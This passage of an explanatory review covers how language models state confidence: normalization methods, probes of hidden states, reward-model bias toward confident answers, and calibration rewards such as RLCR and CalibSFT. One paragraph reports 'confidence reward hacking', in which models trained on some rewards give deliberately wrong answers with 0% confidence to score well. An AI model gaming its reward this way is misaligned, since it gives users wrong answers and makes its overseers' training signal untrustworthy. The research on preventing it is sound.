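Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the excess to correct a model's confidence, in a method they call Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO). Their explanation of the excess begins with suggestibility. When a model knows little about a subject, a claim's presence in the input is enough to raise the model's confidence in it. Asked about a little-known actor, a model might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to 1990.

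They write the stated confidence in a claim *c* as

*s*(*c*) = β × *b*(*c*),

where *b*(*c*) is the confidence that the model would have without the push from the input, and β is an inflation factor. They then assume that β is about the same for all rival answers to one question, because these draw on the same patch of knowledge. If the underlying confidences *b* are coherent and the list is complete, they add up to 1. Adding up the stated confidences therefore gives β, and dividing by it recovers the underlying figures:

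β = Σ *s*(*c*), and *b*(*c*) = *s*(*c*) / β.

If the total is below 1, the method leaves the confidences alone, since the right answer may be missing from the list.

Applying this to an answer requires rival answers, which the model generates itself. They come from a search for its most probable alternatives or, when token probabilities are hidden, from asking it for a list. The model then rates each one in a separate conversation, because if it rated them together, it could use simple arithmetic to make the confidences add up, which would hide the inflation.

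Some of the generated rivals will be duplicates, and others will not contradict the original answer. Two weights correct for this, both computed with a small additional model trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The first divides a claim's contribution by the number of claims on the list that imply it, including itself, so two wordings of one fix count half each. The second reduces the contribution of a claim that is compatible with the original answer. Asked what a film character kept in her cello case, the language model answered "a gun". Its rivals "a jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins" each counted about half, and "a secret weapon" counted very little because it may well be a gun.

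The last step averages the result with self-consistency, giving each equal weight. Of ten calls to the model, five are used for rivals and five for repeated attempts.

On trivia questions, the corrected confidences were clearly better. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the ECE was 0.240 for the plain rating, 0.171 after division by the total and 0.097 for the full method. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.817, 0.853 and 0.879. Self-consistency alone had an ECE of 0.236 and an AUROC of 0.785, and it was still worse than the full method when given a hundred attempts instead of ten. Without the weights, the ECE after division was 0.358, worse than with no correction.

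Results were weaker when the method could use only text, which is all most users have. For GPT-4.1 on difficult factual questions, the full method was then better calibrated than self-consistency (ECE of 0.161 against 0.220) but worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.605 against 0.750).

Each of these AUROCs compares answers to different questions, one per question. Dividing by the total can improve such a comparison because the total differs from question to question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that it tends to be higher when the model's answer is wrong, for Qwen3-8B on trivia and for GPT-4.1 on the harder questions, so a high total is a useful sign that the model may not know the answer. Within one question, however, every candidate's confidence is divided by roughly the same total.

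In the timeout example, three ratings of 80% total 240%, so rescaling to a total of 100% turns each into 33%. This is the flat-33 report, which saves the engineer no time. The inflated report of 95%, 85% and 75% becomes 37%, 33% and 29%. Rescaling keeps the correct order but also leaves the ratios unchanged, so an engineer who divides by the repair times still starts with C and still needs 53 minutes.

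The normalised ratings are 33% for every fix, so only the self-consistency half of the average can distinguish them. Suppose that 14 of 20 attempts propose A, four propose B and two propose C. Averaging these shares with 33% gives 52% for A, 27% for B and 22% for C. Dividing these figures by the repair times gives the order C, A, B and an expected time of 41.5 minutes. Using the shares alone would have put A first and led to about 35 minutes, so including the normalised ratings makes the ranking worse in this case.

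### Is the inflation really shared?

The assumption that the model inflates every confidence by the same factor can be tested, because no confidence can exceed 100%. Suppose the underlying confidences were 80%, 15% and 5%. The factor could then be at most 1.25, which would raise A from 80% to 100% and the total to 125%. A model that rates all three fixes at 80%, for a total of 240%, therefore cannot be inflating those underlying confidences by the same factor. Either it has no preference among the fixes, or it inflates the weak ones more than the strong one. In the second case, dividing by the total cannot recover the preference.

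In general, a total of β implies that no underlying confidence is above 1/β. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give an example in which this bound is very low. They asked GPT-4.1 how many years a certain official served as mufti of Tunisia. It answered two and listed nine other numbers. When asked about each of the ten separately, it gave 100% to eight and 80% to the other two. The weighted total was 956%, so the method reduces the confidence in the original answer to 10%. Low confidence is sensible here because that answer was wrong. But the right answer, three years, had also received 100%, along with seven wrong ones, so the ratings do not distinguish it from them.

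Ratings from token probabilities varied more on the same question, from 12% for 22 years to 90% for both three years and 11 years. The token probabilities thus held some information about the order of the candidates that was lost in the written percentages, which were bunched near the maximum. One question proves little, but the result is consistent with the weaker discrimination of the text-only method.

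### Asking for all the candidates at once

A simpler approach is to have the model assign probabilities to all the candidates in a single answer. The prompt can ask for a fixed number of guesses with a probability for each (a top-k list), or for a full distribution that adds up to 100%. Even when the prompt asks for a full distribution, the probabilities don't always add up. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for a probability for every option in multiple-choice questions and, when the total was not 1, divided each probability by the total.

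Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, compared three requests: a single answer with its confidence, two guesses with a probability each, and a full distribution. For questions without fixed options, the distribution included "None of the above". They reason that a model has to consider the alternatives before it can divide 100% among them. The table gives the ECE for each request, with AUROC in brackets.

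| Test and model | Single confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard medical questions, GPT-4.1 | 0.564 (0.551) | 0.402 (0.583) | 0.290 (0.656) |
| Mixed academic questions, GPT-4.1 | 0.172 (0.715) | 0.092 (0.798) | 0.045 (0.812) |
| Diagnosis from case reports, GPT-4.1 | 0.263 (0.629) | 0.165 (0.654) | 0.030 (0.663) |
| Easier medical questions, GPT-4.1 | 0.053 (0.679) | 0.041 (0.822) | 0.073 (0.812) |
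| Olympiad problems, Qwen3-4B | 0.239 (0.741) | 0.281 (0.774) | 0.305 (0.653) |

The full distribution helped most where the model was often wrong. On the easier medical questions, where GPT-4.1 was 94% accurate, it made calibration slightly worse, and DeepSeek-V3's ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.096. On the olympiad problems it hurt results across the board, and accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. The proposed explanation is that a model works through a mathematical problem step by step towards one result and has no real alternatives to compare. Training with a reward for accurate confidence largely reversed the harm.

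Better distributions did not lead to better answers. On the hard medical questions, GPT-4.1 was right 42% of the time when it gave a single answer and 40% of the time when it gave a distribution. The distribution did make the model's confidence in its chosen answer more accurate, which helps a user decide whether to trust that answer but not which alternative to try next.

Other tests of top-k lists have had mixed results. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked for ten guesses at once, GPT-4.1's ECE on hard factual questions was 0.338, compared with 0.547 when it rated its one answer separately. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, asking for ten guesses raised the ECE from 0.240 to 0.341. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes a similar split in a 2023 study of GPT-4, where asking for four guesses instead of one lowered the ECE on two sets of questions and raised it on a third.

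Jhang's own experiments include recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the task is slightly different. The model gives five weighted estimates of the probability of one statement. In all 15 set-ups, this reduced the share of answers at exactly 0% or 100%, by between 7 and 39 percentage points. In some, it also made the model respond less to new evidence, by up to 14 points, so less extreme figures can be less informative.

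Asking for a list can also change the candidates. Puri and colleagues trained a small model to give one diagnosis and its confidence in it, and the diagnosis was plausible 55% of the time. When they asked the same model for three diagnoses at once, the first was plausible only 32% of the time. Training on lists raised this to 43%. But in programming tasks, asking for a list raised the share of first solutions that were right from 27% to 35%, and training on lists raised it to 48%.

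Showing a model ready-made options has a larger effect, but it rarely carries over to real problems, where the engineer has no guarantee that the right fix is among the options. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave six models the right answer shuffled among three wrong ones. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, while those of the three smallest models fell from about 0.80 to 0.36–0.37. But GPT-4o's accuracy also rose from 35% to 73%, which could account for most of its improvement even if its confidence had hardly changed.

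### Several right answers

When several candidates are right, confidence can err in the opposite direction. In the headache example in the first section, agreement dropped because the model alternated between two suitable drugs. To measure this effect, Wang, Ni and colleagues built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years allows more right answers while keeping the questions otherwise similar. Ten experts checked the underlying facts, because a correct reply would be marked wrong if it were missing from the list of right answers.

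For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one right answer to 62% on those with six. Meanwhile, agreement among its attempts fell from 51% to 36%, and its confidence in the best guess of a top-k list fell from 82% to 57%. Its plain stated confidence was near the ceiling throughout, so it fell only from 95% to 92%. Agreement fell almost three times as much for this model as for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model can give more of the right answers and switches among them more often, so it looks less certain when confidence is measured by agreement.

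The effect also makes comparisons between questions less reliable. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.802 on questions with one right answer, but 0.753 on a mixture of all four kinds of question. The AUROC of confidence from the top-k list fell from 0.607 to 0.484, slightly worse than chance.

Dividing by a total would make this error worse if it treated compatible answers as rivals. Two drugs that each deserve 95% confidence would each get 50%. DINCO's second weight should prevent this, provided that the small judging model correctly classifies the two answers as compatible.

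Wang, Ni and colleagues instead add up the token probabilities of the different answers that the model produces. This sum can be far below 100% when the model spreads its probability over many answers that don't appear in any attempt. Adding up each answer's share of the attempts would be useless because those shares always total 100%. The sum of token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.767 on the mixed questions, a small gain over agreement, and did as well as agreement on questions with one right answer. The method requires access to token probabilities, and it gives one figure for the whole question, so it cannot rank the answers.

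## What a model's stated confidence reports

When an assistant gives fixes A, B and C 80% each, the number could reflect the evidence that each fix is right. It could also reflect how likely the model is to stick with each fix if challenged, or just a habit of sounding sure, learned from people's written advice. A single figure may mix all three influences, but only the evidence helps the engineer rank the fixes.

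### Do models know more than they say?

Many researchers argue that a model's stated confidence leaves out internal information about whether its answer is right. They infer this from the claim that signals inside the model separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

The internal signals are mostly hidden states, lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Researchers record the hidden states for many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the hidden states.

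*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a typical gap between stated confidence and the model's internal signals for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence was at the ceiling for 97.7% of answers, and its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. A measure based on the model's token probabilities reached 0.701, and a probe on its last layer reached 0.805. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes did better than stated confidence, in three subject areas.

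Better calibration is weaker evidence for the argument. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time, and a probe reduced the expected calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044. But the probe was trained on known outcomes, and using the same outcomes to correct the stated figures, as Ding and colleagues did, could also reduce the error.

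A probe may also succeed just by detecting which questions are hard, which wouldn't help anyone choose between three fixes for one timeout. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same logic question. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the 2.6-billion-parameter model had stated an answer. The hidden states therefore reflected more than difficulty, although the same test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a closely related model. Kirin also trained a separate language model to judge the same 48 tokens as text. It did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was also in the visible text.

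Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an even stronger effect of visible text when models wrote logical conclusions. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features such as length and completeness predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden states. The wrong answers were often obvious fragments. The first premise is therefore true in many tests, but the signal is often visible in the text.

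Villuri and colleagues also traced where one model lost information. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the difference between the model's own scores for YES and NO. That difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it always favoured YES. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank to about 0.01.

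So most of the information was still in the token probabilities and was lost when the model had to choose one word. The same may happen when a model reports "90%" for several slightly different preferences, although Villuri and colleagues tested only yes-or-no replies.

If a model's stated confidence loses information, training might restore it. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all. The preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right. Training lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Most of the 1,107 remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from.

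Cacioli then departed from the plan and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised AUROC to 0.774. A control with the same answers but shuffled targets reached only 0.501. The retrained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy was still only 49.7%. Cacioli calls the targets self-consistency, but they are counts of right answers, so they depend on an answer key. The experiment shows that training can make stated confidence more informative, at least in one small model, but with only two values, at least two of the three fixes would still tie.

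### Readiness to stand by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence predicts a model's later behaviour better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. A model answered a question and then rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The first step didn't mention this choice.

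The ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across eight models, four sets of questions and several ways of asking. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities.

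The difference alone doesn't show that the ratings measure readiness, because it would also appear if each rating were only a rough estimate of correctness and the model stood by every answer it rated above 70%. Such ratings would predict the choice perfectly but correctness only roughly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder of one type of rating still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

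Kumaran interprets the remainder as readiness to commit. The remainder could also reflect a persistent error, since a model that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one would rate it highly and stand by it. Either way, the extra confidence doesn't help a user judge whether the answer is right.

Hidden states gave a similar result. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer, before the model was offered the choice, predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as combining the model's ratings with its token probabilities. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a related finding by Miao and Ungar that the pattern in hidden states that tracks accuracy is almost unrelated to the one behind stated confidence.

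If stated confidence mostly reflects readiness, we should expect similar figures for A, B and C, because the assistant has already chosen to propose all three. But this remains a conjecture for lists, because Kumaran tested only one answer per question.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal confidence causes a model to answer or abstain. They computed the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence trials, then added it to the model's hidden states or subtracted it from them while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift towards low confidence, 28.2% with no shift, and 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence.

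The model's behaviour therefore depends on an internal signal that works like confidence. Part of the effect may be a direct push towards answering, because the researchers defined high confidence by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of abstaining. The hidden states just before the answer also contained little information about whether it was correct, separating right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

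### A circuit that raises confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high stated confidence in wrong answers. Two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, answered questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the right one, left the rest of the conversation unchanged, and selected the cases in which this sharply lowered the model's confidence. They then traced which components caused the drop.

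A small circuit accounted for most of the inflation. In each model, cutting 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections removed 74–79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones. Weakening the ten most important components reduced expected calibration error on factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama.

To test whether the circuit reacts to the truth of the answer, Zhao and colleagues tried other substitutions in Qwen. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had wrongly answered "architect". The table shows how much each type of substitution lowered the model's preference for high numbers, averaged over many questions.

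| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with a wrong one lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the right one. The circuit therefore seems to support whatever the model originally answered, whether or not that answer is correct. This differs from the ownership bias in the previous section, because every replacement appeared in the model's own turn.

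The result covers only the selected cases. Zhao and colleagues excluded those in which the right answer raised confidence, and a separate search of those cases found an entirely different set of top components. Correctness may therefore affect stated confidence through a different mechanism. The lower ECE also doesn't show better ranking, since a standard correction reduced Llama's ECE to 0.008 without changing the order of its stated confidence values.

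### How the request changes the number

If stated confidence is partly a habit of speech, it should depend on wording as well as evidence. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced stated confidence to the training examples that influenced it. In some cases, examples that merely contained expressions of confidence had more influence than examples about the question's subject. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied models whose reasoning relied on corrupted input and concluded that their stated confidence was a crude check on whether the output looked plausible.

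*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three ways of asking five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, two points lost for a wrong one, and zero for a pass. If the three methods measured the same thing, their results should agree closely, but the rank correlations were only between −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean identical order.

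The models' decisions also often conflicted with their stated confidence. If *q* is the chance of being right, answering earns *q* − 2(1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive when *q* is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should answer. Of 15,000 stated confidence values, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models still passed in 26.8% of those cases. This seems to conflict with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts such decisions, but Kumaran tested much larger models, and values this close to the maximum vary too little to predict much.

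Rewording can also prevent a model from giving a usable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in fewer than 5% of its replies to one paraphrase of the question on three of five tests. The overconfidence was more stable. On a hard test, five small models were right 16–29% of the time and overstated their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points on average. They remained overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

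### When stated confidence works well

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found much better discrimination in DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 100 trivia questions and gave its confidence in the same reply. With one disputed question excluded, AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet.

The sample included only nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet, so a few different ratings could noticeably change the result. Automatic marking had also rejected seven right answers, which would have made the models look overconfident if the researchers had not corrected the marks.

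| Source | Models and task | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.554 |
| Kumaran | GPT-4o and three open models, hard multiple-choice questions | 0.51–0.68 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, trivia | 0.956 and 0.937 |

The first and last rows use questions from the same trivia collection, so newer, more capable models are a likely reason for the improvement. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because GPT-4o and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 are also in the middle row. The task probably matters too. DeepSeek and Sonnet answered more than 90% of their questions correctly, and a model may easily notice the few obscure ones. Kumaran's questions were harder, and the wrong options were often plausible.

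The prompt had a smaller effect on the two newer models than on the small Qwen models. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence in the same answer, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. This still moved 4–9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold, which could change whether someone checks them.

These are encouraging results for deciding which answers to check, but they compare answers to different questions, not three fixes for the same timeout.

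### Signals a user can obtain

Any user can read a model's list of solutions, ask it for a numerical confidence, or count how often its repeated answers agree. But many interfaces hide token probabilities, and only people who run the model themselves or work for its developer can see its hidden states.

A user who cannot see hidden states may not lose much. Once Kirin had measured the agreement among several finished attempts at a question, the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold. That result comes from one small model, though.

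Whether agreement between attempts or stated confidence better separates right from wrong answers depends on the model. In the small Qwen models, agreement among ten attempts did better than the five confidence phrases. For DeepSeek and Sonnet, agreement with three further attempts had an AUROC of only 0.765 and 0.790, well below stated confidence. Three attempts allow only four levels of agreement, which causes many ties. In addition, all three further attempts repeated the same mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

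### Wording and order

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong et al., 2026) represents the confidence that wording conveys as a range of probabilities, because "probably" may mean 60% to one reader and 80% to another. Its method estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using past results, and has a model rewrite the answer with a suitable hedge. This improved calibration by up to 58%, although language models rather than people judged how confident the hedges sounded.

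The correction cannot separate fixes that have the same confidence wording, but the method can also start from other signals, such as how often repeated attempts produce the same fix. If 14 of 20 attempts produce A and two produce C, the rewritten answer could describe A as likely and C as unlikely.

The order of a list could also carry information. If the model's choice of first fix followed the true chances, that fix would be the right one in

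0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 66.5%

of incidents, twice the rate for a random order. But the choice may not follow them, and asking for a list can make the first candidate worse, as Puri and colleagues found with diagnoses.

Direct evidence on position is limited. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions. The odds that the right answer came first were 1.76 times as high when the options had no labels such as A and B. For example, if labelled questions had the right answer first 30% of the time, unlabelled ones would have it first about 43% of the time. But the models wrote the other options to be wrong, so this doesn't show that they put their best suggestion first when all the suggestions are serious.

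The order of a list can also affect which item a model chooses. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the right tool 80% of the time when that tool was listed first and 67% of the time when it was listed tenth. Two other models did slightly better when the right tool was tenth. An engineer who pastes the three fixes back into a chat and asks for the best one should therefore try more than one order.

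Being listed first is at most weak evidence that a fix is right. The engineer can learn more by asking for the list several times in new conversations and counting how often each fix comes first.

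## How training makes confidence high and alike, and how it can be trained to differ

A model's stated confidence depends partly on what its training rewarded. Pre-training rewards good predictions of the next token, and post-training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Neither normally rewards a model for stating a confidence that matches its success rate. Researchers have studied the effect on stated confidence and tried rewards that make a model state different confidences for good and bad answers.

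### Before and after post-training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pre-training tends to calibrate token probabilities. Pre-training minimizes log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose a base model gives 90% to a kind of continuation that turns up only 70% of the time. Its average loss is 0.76, and lowering the 90% to 70% would reduce the loss to 0.61. Training therefore tends to remove such mismatches when a simple adjustment can fix them. The formal version of the argument covers only one probability threshold, so it doesn't guarantee a low ECE.

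OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but it was less so after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the same comparison for six open models, using the token probabilities of the four options in academic questions. Post-training raised the average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19 and accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 0.03 to the ECE. Together, these changes raised the ECE of the smaller Gemma 3 model from 0.06 to 0.42, but that of the larger Llama model only from 0.06 to 0.11. The details of post-training therefore seem to matter a lot.

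Base models are well calibrated mostly in their token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same base models for a percentage, the average ECE was already 0.39, and it was 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. Pre-training teaches a model which percentages people tend to write, but gives it no feedback on its own success rate. Post-training thus makes an existing problem worse, but it doesn't always ruin discrimination. In the previous section, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, both post-trained, separated right from wrong trivia answers well.

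### What post-training rewards

One common form of post-training starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the assistant then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) tested whether reward models give higher scores to confident answers. They added a random confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another copy. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse of the pair it came from.

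Leng and colleagues also compared assistants before and after this stage of training. On common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly gave the highest. To test whether the reward model was responsible, the researchers retrained it to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Assistants trained with the new reward model were better calibrated than those trained on the same prompts with the old one. On school mathematics, a Llama 3 model's ECE was 6.4 points lower than after standard training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. This is good evidence that reward models cause some of the overconfidence, at least in small models from 2024. The experiment used numerical confidence scores, so it doesn't show directly that reward models also score phrases such as "this will fix it" more highly.

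Automatic checks create a different incentive. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best idea has a 15% chance of being right, proposing it earns 0.15 points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade in this way, including SWE-bench, which tests software patches. They suggest that each question should instead announce a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then earns

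*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive only if *p* is above *t*. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and the 15% idea would lose 0.70 points on average.

Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it states 90% confidence, because stated confidence doesn't affect the score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that combine facts from two paragraphs, some of which had been removed, and rewarded only correctness. The trained model was right 63% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same values it would get by stating 100% for every answer. The base model's AUROC was only 0.54, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even before this training.

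Reward models give higher scores to answers stated with high confidence, whether the answers are good or bad. This pushes every confidence figure towards the top of the scale, leaving little room for differences, whereas adding ten points to each figure would keep A far ahead of C. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't counteract this push, because a model gets no extra reward for stating less confidence in a weaker candidate. This is a plausible explanation for the equal confidences in A, B and C, but the experiments behind it rated one answer at a time, not a list.

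### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that depends on the stated confidence as well as the answer. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

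*p* [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The subtracted term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true chance. It then earns *p*² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For fix A, stating the true chance of 80% earns 0.64. For fix B, stating the true chance of 15% earns 0.02, while stating 80% earns −0.40.

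If a model were rewarded for calibration alone, it could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding the point for correctness prevents this if calibration is scored by squared error, but not if it is scored by log loss. With log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it occurs in training when the reward permits it. They show that a reward using squared error prevents it as long as the squared error has no more weight than correctness.

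RLCR gives that maximum weight, so the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. Both are 0, and both occur when the stated confidence is 0%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) therefore proposes a reward under which every right answer earns at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

Tan and colleagues also connect such rewards to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues suggest. A model that states 60% confidence would in effect answer at any target below 60%. Averaging its scores over all targets, with more weight on the lower ones, gives exactly the RLCR reward, so one stated number can replace a series of tests with different penalties.

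On the two-paragraph questions, Damani and colleagues found that RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Its AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50, and its accuracy was almost the same, at 62%. On six unfamiliar tests, its ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46. Most of the improvement came from the reward. The ordinary model still had an ECE of 0.34 when it was only prompted to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number.

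RLCR also made the model's confidence in rival answers more coherent. When the model answered the same question repeatedly, its confidences in the different answers added up to close to 100% on the kind of question it had trained on. On unfamiliar questions the total still exceeded 100%, but by less than after ordinary training.

### The numbers a model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels that a model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many mathematics problems from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and most of the wrong answers also had high stated confidence. When they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. A model can reduce its average overconfidence by replacing the number it usually states with a slightly lower one, without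 learning which of its answers are wrong.

The mathematics of the training explains why the favourites persist. Suppose the model states confidence value *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, that value earns an average reward *u*ᵢ, and *J* is the average reward over all the values the model states. The training signal for value *i* is

∂*J*/∂η*ᵢ* = π*ᵢ* (*u*ᵢ − *J*),

where η*ᵢ* is the internal score that determines π*ᵢ*. The bracket is the advantage of this value over the model's usual choices. Because π*ᵢ* multiplies it, a value that the model rarely states gets a weak signal, however good it is.

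Fix B has a 15% chance of being right. Suppose the model states 90% confidence in it in 99 of 100 attempts and 15% in the other. The calibration part of the reward averages −0.69 for 90% and −0.13 for 15%, so stating 15% scores much better. But the signal favouring 15% is only 0.01 × 0.56, or about 0.006. If the model stated both figures equally often, the signal would be 0.14, about 25 times as strong.

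Although AUROC stayed flat in that finding, it rose in the same paper's final results on eight mathematics benchmarks, from 0.719 for the original model to 0.824 with RLCR. Damani and colleagues also found an increase. The concentrated starting confidence therefore seems to limit discrimination without preventing all improvement. Some of its effects remained after training. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's success rate fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

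The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage before reinforcement learning that trains the model to state a wider range of confidences. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 80% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 90% and the wrong ones 40%. If 15% are right, the targets are 57.5% and 7.5%. Right and wrong answers to the same question therefore have different targets, while the average target still equals the success rate.

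Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 answers have the same result, and 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore select the same number of examples for each target value. They train the model to output the target for all of these answers, but train it on the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
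|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
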